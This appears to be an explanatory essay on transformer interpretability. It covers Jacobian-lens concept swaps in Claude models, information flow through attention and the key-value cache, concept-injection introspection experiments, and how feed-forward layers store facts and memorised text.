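If Jₗ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Including later positions lets the lens detect a word the model might write many tokens later. Because the lens averages over prompts, a direction scores highly for "spider" only if it tends to make the model write "spider" across prompts. The lens gives a ranked list of tokens, so it can miss concepts that have no token of their own.

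In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the lists were mostly noise for the first third of the layers. After that they often contained words that were neither in the text nor about to be written, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token. In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the list included "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence.

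### Exchanging one concept for another

Each token has its own Jacobian-lens vector. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, combinations of these vectors can produce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the "J-space" narrowly, as the states formed by adding a few of the vectors (usually no more than 25) with positive weights. They split each activation into the nearest such state and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

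To test whether this small part of the state matters, the researchers swapped concepts within it. They expressed the state's component along two lens vectors as two coordinates, swapped the coordinates, and left everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although the prompt never names the animal. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap made the answer for the new concept the model's top choice 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

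Exchanging "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17 per cent earlier than exchanging "8" for "6". The two exchanges should take effect at the same depth if the first changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector contained a bit of the "8" vector. The researchers also estimated each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, and divided that estimate into its J-space part and the rest. Exchanging the J-space part changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Exchanging the rest, which held most of the variance, changed the answer on only 28 per cent, and this fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed. So most of the remainder's influence also passed through the J-space.

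In longer calculations, the intermediate results appeared in the right order. When Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers.

In another experiment, the same exchange of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the model therefore doesn't keep a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. That is reasonable for countries, but the full set of trials also covered months, animals and number words, and the exchange succeeded in only 76 of all 192 cases, rising to 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the lens had barely detected the original concept, as with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in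 directions that don't line up with the words for them.

In one of the experiments, the model had to choose a strategy. The prompt gave a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and said the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad. It asked the model to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with one letter. At the prompt's final full stop, the lens listed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and exchanging them reversed the model's choice in both directions. The prompt named both strategies, so the model didn't have to invent either, but it selected one during the forward pass and recorded the selection in the residual stream, where later layers used it.

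### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space by removing the state's components along the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They spared the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid deleting the answer itself. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. The model did about as well as before at multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. It fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, a simple cipher and trivia questions. Its performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps.

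The researchers concluded that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and routine processing doesn't. But the difference in scores could also come from how the model had to answer. Scores held up mostly on tasks that let the model choose among given options or copy from a text, and fell mostly on tasks that required it to produce its own words. They also fell on trivia questions, even though these often need only a single act of recall.

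A narrower experiment counts against the duller explanation. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that went with it. Asked for the language, the model now answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo where it had previously named García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish, which certainly requires words of its own. (The exchange left the passage itself alone, so the model could still take the language from there.)

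The model can also keep information outside the J-space until it needs that information to answer a question. When it continued a text with lines of even width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

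### The critics

The word "workspace" in the paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that many brain processes can read. Anthropic invited comments from two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, among others. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the two welcome the work but list differences from the brain. A transformer has no dedicated workspace cells and, within a forward pass, none of the loops that sustain activity in the cortex. They also want evidence that concepts enter the J-space all or nothing, as they believe they do in conscious perception, and note that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items people can hold in mind.

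Anthropic ran further experiments in response. When it fed the model a blend of two countries' embedding vectors, early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through, the state switched abruptly to one country or the other. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at any point, and one or two in any single layer. The count of 25 was high partly because several related words can stand for one idea.

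These objections concern the resemblance to a brain. Even without any resemblance, replacing "spider" with "ant" would still change the answer from 8 to 6. But the low capacity matters here because it limits how many unrelated intermediate results a model could combine without writing anything down.

Gurnee and colleagues found that feed-forward layers amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and took this as a sign that many components read them. Butlin and colleagues, in the same collection, question this as evidence for a single shared store because the lens selects directions for their effect on the output. Such directions should be influential anyway, perhaps each in its own way. Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are specially available for reasoning and report, but leave open whether these form one system.

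Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. In his commentary, he reports that some tests succeeded, including translation, but that poetry and arithmetic failed, which he thinks may be due to a weaker model or to mistakes by his team. The results on two-step facts were more troubling, because exchanging the final answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate concept. Nanda suggests that "France" and "Paris" may share a general direction for Frenchness, so that the model only has to add "capital city" to it rather than take two steps. This possibility weakens the case for two-step reasoning in Qwen, but it is less likely to explain the results for Claude, where the two exchanges took effect at different depths. Nanda remains convinced that models keep intermediate results in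 some such store.

An independent test on GPT-2, posted online in 2026, found the Jacobian lens worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in the small version and 22 of 23 in the medium one. Next-token accuracy is an odd standard for a tool meant to reveal intermediate steps, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves found that the lens's accuracy was low in the middle layers of Claude. But the lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, which it should be good at recovering. The test undermines the idea that the Jacobian lens works better than the logit lens on every transformer. It does not weaken the results on Claude, because it included no multi-step questions or exchanges of concepts.

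### Beliefs about where the text comes from

Both lenses can find only what corresponds to a word. In a small enough experiment, theory can predict exactly what the residual stream holds, whether or not it corresponds to a word. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Riechers and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on text from hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move.

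Take a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, over and over. Its hidden states are Z (a 0 comes next), O (a 1 comes next) and R (a random bit comes next). A reader who arrives midway and sees a 1 can't be sure whether it was the fixed 1 or a random one. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the process is now in R with probability 2/3 and in Z with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, it can't have come from Z, so the process was in R and must now be in Z. In general, the ideal reader updates by the rule

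new belief(s′) ∝ Σₛ belief(s) · P(token, s′ | s)

These beliefs contain more than a prediction of the next token. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start, after "10", and whenever the process is certainly in R. The beliefs in these three cases differ only in what they imply about later bits.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a process whose ideal beliefs form a fractal in that triangle. They trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 numbers per vector, only to predict the next token, then fitted a linear regression from its final residual stream to the ideal beliefs. The regression reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

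The network can't have copied the beliefs from its training data, because the hidden states never appear in it. The same token also leads to different beliefs depending on what came before. The residual stream therefore holds a conclusion about what produced the present text rather than a recalled piece of earlier text. We don't know how the network reaches that conclusion, because the researchers tested where the beliefs lie but not how the network gets from one to the next. A network this small might have memorised the right belief for each short string. The researchers also had no evidence about models trained on natural language.

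### Present in the state, but perhaps not used

Like any probe, that regression doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Claude doesn't always use what its state holds. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often when the model continued the passage as when it named the language, but replacing it had no effect on the continuation.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, examined the problem in a task with a known formula. They trained ten-layer transformers to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and return that digit of N written in base B:

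y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, we divide 255 by 16, round 15.9 down to 15 and get the digit 15. Three networks averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of N and B that were absent from training. If they followed the formula, N / Bᴰ should appear as an intermediate value. Linear probes at the position of D recovered both this quotient and its rounded value with an R² of 0.96 (where 1 is perfect). Some of that accuracy did not come from training, because the same probes also did fairly well on networks with random weights.

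Darade and Thorat then replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from D's position with those from another run, the donor. If the answer depended on the quotient stored there, a donor with a different N or B should have changed it. In both cases, the networks gave their original answer every time. When the donor had a different D, they gave the donor's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The answer positions therefore used D's position only to determine which digit was requested. A search for the most important connections showed that information about N and B arrived by largely separate routes.

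Darade and Thorat refuted the specific account that the probes had made plausible, in which the position of D computes the quotient and passes it on. They didn't break down the computation at the answer positions, where N, B and D are finally combined, so the networks may still compute a quotient there.

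## Attention over earlier tokens: what passes from one position to the next

The answer positions in those networks took only the choice of digit from D's position, although probes had found much more information there. People often misdescribe what a transformer can pass from one position to another, in opposite ways. Some describe the residual stream as a running state carried from each token to the next. Others describe a model that keeps only the token it has just written.

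The residual stream at a new position starts from that token's embedding vector and doesn't include the final state at the previous position. But through the key-value cache, the new position can use much of what the model computed at earlier positions and didn't output as text.

### A grid of layers and positions

We can lay the states out as a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. The embedding vectors form the bottom row, and the top row holds the states that give the next-token scores. Write xₗ(i) for the state at position i after layer l. The model computes it from

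xₗ₋₁(1), xₗ₋₁(2), …, xₗ₋₁(i)

which are the states one row down, in the same column and in every column to the left. A result can therefore move up its own column through the residual stream, or to the right through attention, but never down.

Suppose a model needs 20 layers at one token to detect that the speaker is being sarcastic. At the next token, layer 21 is the first that can read this result, even though it is already in memory. Layer 3 can use it only if the model generates text that conveys it, because the sampler picks a token from the final layer's output and that token's embedding enters the first layer at the next position. Whatever the last feed-forward layer adds can reach later positions only through the sampled token, since no layer above reads it. Each read also takes a layer, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can chain together without writing any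 of them out.

Designers accept this apparent waste because it lets a computer process all positions in parallel during training, as the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*. The post compares a transformer to a program with one block of memory per layer, each containing one cell per position. At each block, the program writes to the cell for its current position, then reads that cell and all earlier ones. Because the whole training text is available in advance, the computer can run every position through layer 1 at once, then every position through layer 2, and so on. If layer 1 could read what layer 20 had worked out at the previous token, the computer would have to finish each token before starting the next, as it did with older recurrent networks. The drawback is that the more processing a result has received by the time a later position reads it, the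 fewer layers remain to work on it.

### Counting the routes

Information can usually get from one cell to another in several ways. Take the words "Bolivia exports mostly", and suppose that something about Bolivia has to get from the first word, where layer 5 can read it, to the attention step of layer 6 at the third word. There are three possibilities:

- A head in layer 5 at "mostly" reads it from "Bolivia", and the residual stream carries it up to layer 6.
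- A head in layer 5 at "exports" reads it from "Bolivia", and a head in layer 6 at "mostly" reads it from "exports".
- It stays in the "Bolivia" column through layer 5, and a head in layer 6 at "mostly" reads it from there.

The pseudonymous writer janus gave the general formula in a 2025 post, *How information flows through transformers*, which Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, later summarised in a prompt for one of their experiments. For a distance of m positions and n layers, the number of routes is

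C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! · n!)

With m = 2 and n = 1, the formula gives the three routes above. It counts the ways to divide m steps to the right among n + 1 rounds of attention, since each round can cover any part of the distance. The number grows very quickly, reaching about 2.6 × 10²⁹ for 100 positions and 30 layers.

The number of routes shows that the architecture doesn't cut later tokens off from earlier computation, but it doesn't measure how much information gets through. The formula doesn't include the width of the vectors, so a transformer with a single number in each cell would have exactly as many routes as one with 12,288, though it could carry far less information. The routes also share cells, and they all end in the same vector, where their contributions add up. Most may contribute very little to a given prediction. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) represents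 the model's computation as a graph of this kind and keeps only the most important nodes and connections for each prediction.

### The size of the cache

The amount of storage is a better starting point. For each token, the key-value cache holds

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, which makes 65,536 numbers per token. Its vocabulary contains 128,256 tokens, so log₂ 128,256 or about 17 bits are enough to identify the token itself. If each cached number takes up 16 bits, the cache uses about a million bits per token, some 60,000 times as many as the token needs.

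That ratio compares nominal sizes, and a later position can't get at a million bits of new information. In any one layer it reads from 2,048 of the numbers for each earlier token, half as many as the state contains, and each head blends what it reads into a weighted average. Nor do we know how many of the numbers matter. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tried keeping only the strongest half of the directions in the key and value projections of two small models. By their measure, those directions held over 95 per cent of the total strength, but only 5 to 15 per cent of the generated tokens still matched the original output. (Token matching is a harsh test, because one changed word can alter everything after it.)

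### In what sense the cache is redundant

Qasim and colleagues' main claim, published in March 2026, is that the cache is entirely redundant. Leaving out the split into heads, the key and value at position p in layer l are

k = R_p · W_K · norm(xₗ₋₁(p))

v = W_V · norm(xₗ₋₁(p))

where R_p is the rotation that encodes the position. Training has fixed the matrices and the position determines the rotation, so anyone who has the state can recompute the key and value exactly. The researchers recorded the state entering each layer in six models with between 135 million and 4 billion weights, and recomputed the keys and values from it. In every layer with ordinary attention, the difference was exactly zero. They also had each model generate 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always choosing the most probable token. The outputs were identical, although generation without the cache took 1.7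 to 3.8 times as long.

The exception was Google's Gemma 3-4B, in which 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. The recomputed values were correct for Gemma too, but the keys were wrong because the method used each token's position in the whole text, while those layers count positions from the start of the window. The wrong keys reduced Gemma's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 49.2 to 25.0 per cent, about what guessing would give. The error came from the recomputation method, since rerunning Gemma on the whole text at each step did reproduce its 30 tokens.

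The researchers also propose saving one state per token and rebuilding the keys and values of all layers from it. Their zero-error check doesn't support this, because it used each layer's own state. Multiplying the state after layer 5 by the matrices of layer 20 doesn't produce the keys of layer 20. The model has to run the layers in between, which also need the states at earlier positions because they attend to them. If the saved state comes from the bottom row, it is the embedding vector, and rebuilding the rest means running the whole model on the text again.

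So we could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens and the weights. Engineers keep it because it saves computation. According to NVIDIA's *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*, the work per token is proportional to the length of the text with a cache and to the square of the length without one. For the newest token in a text of 1,000 tokens, a head makes 1,000 comparisons between queries and keys with a cache, but about 500,000 without one, because it has to redo the comparisons for the earlier tokens too.

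Later positions may still need the cached results, even though the earlier tokens determine them. In long division, the two original numbers determine the quotient, but the next line of the calculation still needs it. A model without a cache computes the earlier keys and values again, in the same cells, and then reads them as before. Qasim and colleagues also tried deleting old entries without recomputing them. The perplexity of a model with 135 million weights, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 26 with everything available to 38 when it could read only the last 128 tokens, and to 135 when it could read only the last 32. Later positions therefore need something from the earlier ones, but this experiment doesn't show whether they need intermediate results or only the words.

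### Looking back for who believes what

In the Aunt Sally prompt, a later position used a single record stored at "Sally". Stories with several characters require more bookkeeping.

Suppose a model is given a story in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Bob believes is in the bottle. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) proposes that a model answers such questions in the following steps.

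1. While reading the story, it gives every character, object and state an ordering ID, which records the order in which they appeared. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object, and beer is the first state.
2. It binds the IDs together in triples. Copies of "first character" and "first object" serve as an address, and the ID "first state" is stored with them.
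3. The words "Bob" and "bottle" in the question bring up copies of the same two IDs. These act as a pointer, and attention finds the address that matches it and retrieves "first state".
4. The model then uses "first state" as a second pointer, which leads to the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call the third step the binding lookback and the fourth the answer lookback. They wrote the scheme as a program and tested whether its variables correspond to representations inside the transformer. The scheme predicts that changing the ordering ID from "first state" to "second state" after the binding lookback should make the model answer "coffee", even though the story is unchanged. If the model merely linked "Bob" to "beer" because the words are close together, this change should make no difference.

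The matching works much as it does in an induction head, except that the model matches roles instead of exact tokens. The model computes the ordering IDs at the earlier positions rather than reading them from the text, and they can reach the question's tokens only through attention.

### Why attention shares are a poor guide

We can't identify such connections only from which positions a head attends to. As in the one-layer model, a head multiplies each attention share by a vector that it computes from the state at that position. A share of 0.9 applied to a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a share of 0.1 applied to a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. The state at position j may also contain information from anywhere earlier in the text, so a head that attends to a full stop may receive a summary of the sentence before it.

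The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* uses a toy experiment to show how misleading attention shares can be. A small transformer learned to read an address and return the bit stored in the memory cell at that address. Flipping the bit in the right cell changed the output about 99.5 per cent of the time, and flipping a bit in any other cell changed it about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the model was using the right cell. With a small memory, the attention shares showed one layer collecting the address and the next attending to the cell. With a larger memory, attention from the final position was hardly concentrated on the right cell for most addresses. Patching, which here meant taking a run with the bit flipped and restoring the original residual stream at one layer and position at a time, revealed the bit's path from its cell to the output across several layers. The path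 was not visible in the attention shares because the model had spread the work over many heads.

That is a reason for caution about studies of longer texts, where attention shares are often the most practical measure. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues looked for sentences in chains of thought with an outsized influence on the final answer or on later sentences. One of their three methods relies on a few attention heads, which they call receiver heads. These keep attending to the same handful of sentences, often from much earlier, instead of spreading their attention over the whole chain.

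*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which reuses the method, identifies receiver heads by the kurtosis of the attention aₛ that a head gives to each earlier sentence s:

kurtosis = average of (aₛ − mean)⁴ / (average of (aₛ − mean)²)²

With 20 earlier sentences, a head that gives all its attention to one of them has a kurtosis of about 18, and a head that divides its attention equally among ten has a kurtosis of 1. A sentence's broadcasting score is the attention it receives through the receiver heads from sentences several steps later. Sentences with high scores count as thought anchors.

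Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's place in the chain also affects how much attention the receiver heads give it, so a high score may partly reflect its position. They therefore also suppressed attention to particular sentences to see which later ones changed. They acknowledge that this forces the model to process something unlike its normal input, and that a later sentence might have two sufficient causes, in which case removing either one alone would change nothing. Their three methods agreed surprisingly well, which is better evidence than the attention shares alone. Even so, the work doesn't show how much later positions draw on a sentence's words and how much they draw on unwritten results stored at the same positions.

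### A concept that never appears in the text

To separate the effect of the cache from that of the text, researchers have to change the cache and leave the text alone. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They computed a vector for "cats" by comparing the model's activations on requests to talk about cats with those on requests to talk about anything. They added this vector to the residual stream in layers 21 to 42 while the model read a first message and a preset reply consisting of an empty pair of brackets. They removed the vector before the second message, which asked whether the model detected an injected thought. They then supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that "yes" came next.

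The text was the same with and without the injection, and nothing altered the activations after the first exchange, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cached keys and values. Recomputing the cache from the text would have removed the concept. This is the only situation discussed here in which the cache holds information that can't be recomputed from the text.

When the prompt gave no further explanation, injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, averaged over nine concepts. The researchers then added both a passage explaining how information moves through the cache, including janus's count of routes, and the abstract of an earlier Anthropic study in which Claude models had detected injected concepts. With these additions, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

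The passage also made the first message longer, which gave the researchers more tokens at which to inject the concept. vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier version of the experiment, had tested whether length explained the increase. The figures for "cat" were:

| First message | "Yes" without injection (%) | "Yes" with injection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.15 | 0.52 |
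| With explanation | 0.76 | 53.1 |
| With explanation, but naming the wrong place for the injection | 3.3 | 22.3 |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.02 | 4.2 |

Length alone evidently accounts for only a small part of the effect, but the explanation given to the model doesn't have to be correct. In the later paper, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of wording and background text. The best one combined the meaningless filler with a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. Its accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A prompt with the false explanation that the weights had been altered worked about as well as one with the true description, so the model probably couldn't identify what the researchers had done to it.

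An injection might simply make the model more inclined to say yes. On factual questions with clear answers, it changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. But on questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the injection raised the probability by up to 25.8 points, in some conditions more than it did for the question about injected thoughts.

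Naming the concept is a harder test. The researchers gave the model the nine concepts as a numbered list, in a new order each time, and used the logit lens to read its choice of number from a late layer. At best, the choice carried 1.66 bits of information about which concept they had injected, out of a possible log₂ 9 = 3.17, which is about as informative as narrowing nine candidates to three. The model picked "programming" correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread". The right number changed with every shuffle, so the injected vector couldn't have favoured it directly, and the model had to connect something in the cache with an entry in the list.

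Whether this is introspection is disputed, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the model can report the intervention. They accept that the injected concept may have persisted in the cache and influenced the answer without a further process recognising it as foreign. Persistence alone is enough to show that information passes from one position to another. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, their own account of the work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues conclude that transformers keep a hidden state within a conversation. This is compatible with the redundancy result, because they add that a provider can recompute the cache without changing the model's next token.

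The experiment shows that the channel exists, but not how much ordinary text depends on it. The injected vectors were strong enough that the model answered a question about its thoughts by praising cats when the "cat" vector stayed active as it wrote. Other models also responded differently to the same prompts. The explanation of the cache helped the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, but it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, well below chance.

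## Feed-forward layers: stored facts and memorised text

The keys and values in a feed-forward layer are fixed weights, unlike those in attention. If a language model contains anything like a lookup table, it should be in these layers.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer as a sum of stored values, each weighted by how well the state x matches its key. The keys kᵢ are the rows of the first matrix, and the values vᵢ come from the second:

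feed-forward(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) · vᵢ

To learn what the keys match, the researchers took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence openings from the training text that matched it best, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. The patterns mostly concerned the last word in the lower layers and more often the topic in the upper layers.

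The pattern was less clear for the values. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of possible next words and compared its top word with the actual next word in the text that best matched the key. In the upper layers, the two agreed up to 3.5 per cent of the time. That is thousands of times more often than chance, but it still means that few entries simply pair a context with its next word. The students also saw only the strongest matches for each key. A typical text activates between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 entries in a layer, so much of a key's activity comes from weaker matches that the students did not describe.

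The layer's output blends hundreds of active entries. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the blend's top word differed from the top word of every entry in the layer. Suppose one entry gives "cat" three points and "dog" two, while another gives "cow" three points and "dog" two. "Dog" has the highest total, though neither entry ranks it first. A database that returned its best-matching record could not produce that answer, so even the most table-like part of a transformer does some computing.

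### Recalling one fact

Consider the prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales, was married to". Before a model can look anything up about Diana, it has to work out that the text is about her, and her name is spread over several tokens. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, reproduce an example from earlier work by Ghandeharioun and others, who copied the state at "Wales" after each early layer into a second run, where the model put it into words. After the first two layers it described a country in the United Kingdom. After layer 4 it described a royal title, and after layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. Only after layer 6 did it describe Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. (The second run had layers of its own, so it may have supplied the marriage once it had her identity.)

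In 2023, Geva and a different group of co-authors proposed an account of the whole process that became standard:

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the state at the subject's last token, here "Wales", with many facts about the subject. The model can't yet select the relevant one, because "was married to" comes later and attention only looks back.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, being married, to the last position in the prompt.
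3. Attention heads at the last position read from "Wales" and extract the fact that fits the relation, which raises the score of the husband's name.

This is retrieval, but it takes several layers and two transfers between positions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) cites a finding by Berglund and colleagues that models which learn "A is B" frequently fail to infer "B is A". This would be expected if the early layers store facts by subject, because a fact stored under Diana doesn't help when the prompt names only Charles.

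Later work has cast the most doubt on where the fact is stored. In 2022, Meng and colleagues traced recall to particular feed-forward layers by patching activations, and rewrote facts by editing the weights there. A year later, Hase and colleagues found that the layer tracing identified was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can override a fact, but not that the model stored the fact there. The 2023 account had already found that some attention heads hold links between subjects and their attributes in their own weights, so step 3 is partly a lookup too.

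Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, ran a cleaner test by training small transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, which have no pattern to learn. Halfway through training, they switched to a new set of sequences, and by the end the models had forgotten the old ones. They then restored a one-layer model's feed-forward weights from before the switch and kept its newer attention weights. Without further training on the old sequences, the model recalled them better than chance, so the feed-forward weights held at least some information specific to those sequences.

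Attention was still essential, because models without working attention failed to learn the sequences at all. More than 80 per cent of the time, a simple classifier could tell from attention's output which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences the model was reading. Attention apparently identifies the sequence, and the feed-forward layers supply its contents. The models also got better at memorising. After the switch, they learned the new sequences faster than they had learned the first set, and the largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, learned some of them after seeing them once. Nothing in the first set could help to predict the second, so the models must have learned a reusable way of storing sequences.

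### Passages learned by heart

A model can express a stored fact, such as whom Diana married, in many ways. Verbatim memory is easier to test because the model has to reproduce exact text. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, took 20 models whose training text is public, gave each one 32 tokens from that text, and counted a passage as memorised if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly. Within a family of models, larger ones had memorised more. Between families the rate differed by up to a factor of 100, and StarCoder, a family trained on code, had the highest rate at nearly 10 per cent. Part of the prompt was often enough to trigger the whole passage, and for StarCoder and another family, Pythia, less than half was generally enough.

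But a model can continue a passage exactly without having memorised it. In most of the families, the largest share of the memorised passages was code or other text with a strict format, which a good model might complete correctly without having seen it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of this in models they trained on web text with all duplicates removed. As the training set grew, the models completed fewer passages from it exactly, until the rate was almost the same as for passages they had never seen. The researchers attribute all the exact completions at that point to generalisation.

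That explanation can't cover everything. Nguyen and colleagues note that commercial models can recite much of the first Harry Potter book when prompted with the first few tokens of its opening chapter. Nobody could derive those sentences from general knowledge of English. Popular books, famous quotations and stock phrases occur many times in ordinary training text, whereas Morris and colleagues had removed every repeat.

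### How many bits the weights hold

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues had to rule out generalisation completely, so they too used random data. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits for a sequence of 64 tokens. No rule can shorten such a sequence. A trained model can, however, if it has memorised some of it, because an ideal compressor needs only −log₂ p bits for data to which the model gives probability p. The amount memorised is the saving:

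bits memorised = (number of tokens × log₂ 2,048) − (−log₂ p)

A model that has learned nothing gives each correct token a probability of 1/2,048, so it needs 704 bits to encode a 64-token sequence. If training raises each of those probabilities to one half, the model needs only 64 bits, and the 640-bit difference is the amount it has memorised. This method counts partial memorisation, which a test of exact recitation would miss.

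The researchers trained models on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total amount memorised stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Across models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight, so most of the digits in a weight don't serve as raw storage. These figures are lower bounds, since training might not have found the best use of the weights.

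Other experiments have produced lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits from models that learned invented facts. Nguyen and colleagues got between 0.5 and 1 bit, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 for models that memorised random labels. The methods differ. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, counted only sequences that a model predicted with at least 90 per cent accuracy, and their models were still slowly improving when training ended. In all the experiments, capacity grew in proportion to the number of weights.

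Even the highest figure leaves little room for verbatim storage. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight it could hold 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens it read. (This assumes that the figure holds for a model 400 times larger than any in the capacity experiments.)

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to improve on unseen text. The researchers suggest that models start to generalise because they can't store every item separately and have to share information between items.

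### Cutting out the memorised part

If recall and reasoning use different weights, it should be possible to damage one without damaging the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. The loss on a memorised passage is very sensitive to changes in certain directions, but these directions differ from passage to passage. Averaged over a lot of text, the loss is almost flat in those directions, but it remains curved in directions that matter for many texts.

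The researchers split each weight matrix W into components:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢ vⱼᵀ

The vectors vⱼ are the main directions in which the matrix's inputs vary, and the uᵢ are the main directions in which the loss responds to its outputs. Multiplying the strengths of the two directions gives each component a curvature score. In the feed-forward layers of three late blocks, they kept the highest-scoring components until these made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They then measured how much of its original score the model kept on each kind of task:

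| Task | Share of original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99 |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |

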